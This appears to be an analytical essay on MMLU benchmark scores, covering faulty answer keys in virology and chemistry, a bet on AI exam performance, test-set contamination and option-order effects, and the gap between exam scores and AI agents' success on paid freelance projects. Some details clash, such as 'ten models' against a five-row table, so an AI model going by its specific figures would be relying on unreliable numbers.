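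|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 60% | 86% | 55% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 91% | 61% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 91% | 59% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 57% | 93% | 60% | 76% |
| Qwen2 (72 billion parameters) | 56% | 88% | 65% | 68% |
| Expert who is always right | 67% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

None of the ten models scored above 60% overall in virology, although all of them got at least 86% on the sound questions. The faulty questions evidently made them look much less knowledgeable about the subject than they were. Faulty questions explain less of the low scores in chemistry, where no model got more than 76% even on the sound ones.

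Some figures in this comparison are unreliable. The paper reports that GPT-4 scored 91% on all the human sexuality questions but 43% on the sound ones. Both scores can't be right, because 83 of the 100 checked questions were sound, and even a perfect score on the other 17 would not bring the total to 91%. The virology scores look more reliable, as all ten models show the same pattern.

The virology ceiling of 67% is an estimate, because the experts checked only 100 of the subject's 166 questions. They judged 33 of the official answers wrong. A perfect expert could reach 75% on the whole subject only if no more than 41 official answers were wrong, which allows at most eight more among the 66 unchecked questions. If exactly 41 were wrong, a random sample of 100 would include 33 or more of them about once in 500 draws. The checkers may also have made mistakes. Their agreement on virology was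 good but not excellent, at 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they would have had to misjudge about a quarter of the 33 to raise the sample's ceiling to 75%.

The result for college chemistry is less uncertain, because the experts checked all 100 questions and their agreement was 0.92. A perfect chemist would score 79%. That meets the 75% minimum that Metaculus' question on general AI used to include, though the chemist could lose only four more marks. The bet that Barnett and Besiroglu offered required more than 80% on every subject, so the chemist would fall short of it.

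So Barnett was right to doubt that GPT-4 had met the bet's condition, at least judging by the version released three months later, which fell short by 20 points or more in both subjects. Gemini Ultra and o1 almost certainly failed too, unless they had learned the exam's wrong answers by training on the test questions, which the bet did not allow. Barnett and Besiroglu had unknowingly set a condition that a knowledgeable model could hardly meet under their rules.

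The old 75% minimum has the same defect because of virology. That would have been a good reason for Metaculus to drop the minimum, whether or not it was the actual reason. If question 5276 has a similar minimum, memorising the answer key would help a model more than learning virology would.

### Contamination and the order of the options

Memorised answers can also raise a model's average. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for memorisation in 47 publicly released models, using results published by other researchers. They compared each model's answers to 1,032 MMLU questions with its answers to paraphrases of the same questions. Knowledge of the material should help a model about equally on both versions, but memorising the exam should help it more on the original wording.

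Xiao and Cheng tested the comparison on small models deliberately trained on the test questions of MMLU or one of three other benchmarks. After a correction for paraphrases that were harder than the originals, these models scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases. Models trained only on legitimate practice material showed no such advantage. The method flagged three quarters of the contaminated models and none of the clean ones.

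Among the 47 public models, the MMLU ranking hardly changed when paraphrases replaced the original questions; the correlation between the two rankings was 0.989, where 1 means identical. Only two models, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Yi-34B, did unusually well on MMLU compared with both the paraphrases and newly written questions. Their advantage over the typical model was 3.5 to 7 points.

This is reassuring for comparing two models, but much less so for judging a model against a fixed threshold, because the method measures each model against the others and cannot detect inflation that they all share. If every model gained four points from having seen the questions, the ranking would stay the same, but a model that scored 92% would have scored only 88% without that exposure. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge this limit. Their 47 models also don't include any of the models that reached 90%.

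A new exam with unfamiliar questions should reveal shared inflation, but only if it is as hard as the original. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, built one with 10,000 unpublished test questions, and GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. At least some of this 14.6-point difference is due to difficulty rather than contamination. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose harder questions, and GPT-4o scored only 79.8% on them before any rewriting. Its score fell by 1.2 points when the researchers reworded the questions and by another 0.7 when they shuffled the options. It fell by the remaining 4.5 points when they replaced an option in about half of the questions with "None of the other choices", which makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen it.

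The 1.9-point drop after rewording and shuffling is the best indication here of how much GPT-4o relied on familiar text. But it was measured on a different set of questions, and GPT-4o could still use memorised facts to answer reworded questions, so the inflation of its MMLU score could be smaller or larger than 1.9 points.

Other evidence seems to show a much bigger effect from the order of the options, but it uses a stricter measure than an ordinary score. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, gave ten open models the original exam and two versions with the options shuffled. Their measure counts only the questions that a model answered correctly in both the original and a shuffled version, averaged over the two shuffles. The best model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, fell from an ordinary score of 80.3% to 75.3% on this measure, and the weakest,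 Gemma-7B-Instruct, from 51.7% to 38.0%.

Random guessing alone would produce much of this drop. A model that reliably answers a share *k* of the questions correctly and guesses the rest gets *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 right on one version, but only *k* + (1 − *k*)/16 right on both. The difference is a quarter of the model's error rate. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 19.7% of the original questions wrong, so it should lose about 4.9 points even if the order of the options made no difference, and it lost 5.0.

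For most of the other models, the drop is one to four points larger than this formula predicts. Some of that extra drop may also be luck, since a model that can rule out an option or two has more lucky answers to lose. Gupta and colleagues' measure removes lucky answers, as they intended, but it doesn't show that strong models depend much on the order of the options. Shuffling may also have made some questions harder, because more than 95% of the original ones list their options in a logical order, such as smallest number to largest.

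Effects of one or two points are still enough to decide whether some models pass a 90% threshold. Gemini Ultra passed so narrowly that almost any inflation would undo its pass. The headline score for o1 is 92.3%, but the table at the end of OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits that score to the preview version and gives o1 itself 90.8%. A loss of 1.9 points would reduce 92.3% to 90.4%, which still passes, but would reduce 90.8% to 88.9%, which does not. Nobody has shown that either model's score was inflated by that much, but the dates on which AI first reached 90% are less certain than the published scores suggest. Inflation doesn't change the result for GPT-4 and its predecessors, which scored below 90% anyway.

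### From exam answers to paid work

Even a fully earned 90% shows only that a model can usually pick the right answer from a list of four. A lawyer or doctor often has to work out what the question is, and has to answer it without a list of options. When o1 beat experts with PhDs on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI wrote that this did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems a PhD should be able to solve.

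Barnett went further in the discussion under the bet he and Besiroglu had offered. He thought there was a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI having a large effect on the economy. AI had been doing well on many benchmarks since 2012, he wrote, and people had usually responded by inventing harder ones.

After conceding the bet, he forecast the two kinds of progress separately. Over the previous two years, his median date for AI scoring very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI radically transforming the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He thought regulation, war or other setbacks might delay the transformation even if the software was very impressive. But he saw a good chance of no major delay, and his single most likely date was around 2034.

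Barnett said his basic model had not changed and he was just more impressed with current technology. But the gap between his two medians had shrunk from about 40 years to 22. He was evidently treating progress on exams as evidence about the larger change too, even though he distinguished between them.

A critic had argued earlier in the same discussion that this evidence was strong. The critic was replying to Barnett, who had written that AI would pass every benchmark in the bet well before it reached general intelligence. The critic said that solving any of the bet's tasks without gaming it would be significant evidence that general AI was not many years away, since it would come only 14 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the current wave of work on neural networks. The critic asked why a machine that could invent a method for solving a new mathematical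 problem couldn't apply that ability to other tasks, such as AI research. The critic added that a warning sign is useful only if it comes early enough for people to act on it.

That argument is less convincing for MMLU than for another of the bet's tasks, winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad requires new proofs, while much of MMLU tests knowledge that a model can learn from textbooks. The condition that nobody had gamed the task also matters more for MMLU, because its questions came from the open web.

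Paid work offers a more direct test than either side had in 2022. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%, almost two years after Gemini Ultra scored 90% on MMLU and more than a year after o1 was announced. It would have been badly wrong to take those models' MMLU scores as proof of professional competence across many fields.

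Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All three would very probably score above 90% on MMLU, so their MMLU scores could hardly show that Claude Fable 5.2 can do about twice as many of these projects as the other two.

The 2025 result supports Barnett's view that good benchmark scores can come well before useful work, but the delay was short. Models took just under three years to go from about 90% on MMLU to completing two in five of these projects, and almost all of the improvement on the projects came in the last thirteen months. If Barnett's gap of 22 years is right, most of it must therefore fall between doing such projects well and changing the world.

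The critic can fairly claim that high exam scores were an early sign of the broader ability of later models. But the models with those scores did not yet have that ability. Developers had to build new systems to achieve it, and even Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional standard on most of the projects.

We also can't determine from the index when radical change will come. It measures only whether an agent's work is good enough, and Barnett expected much of the delay to come from obstacles it doesn't measure, such as companies' reluctance to hand over their work to agents and government restrictions on doing so.
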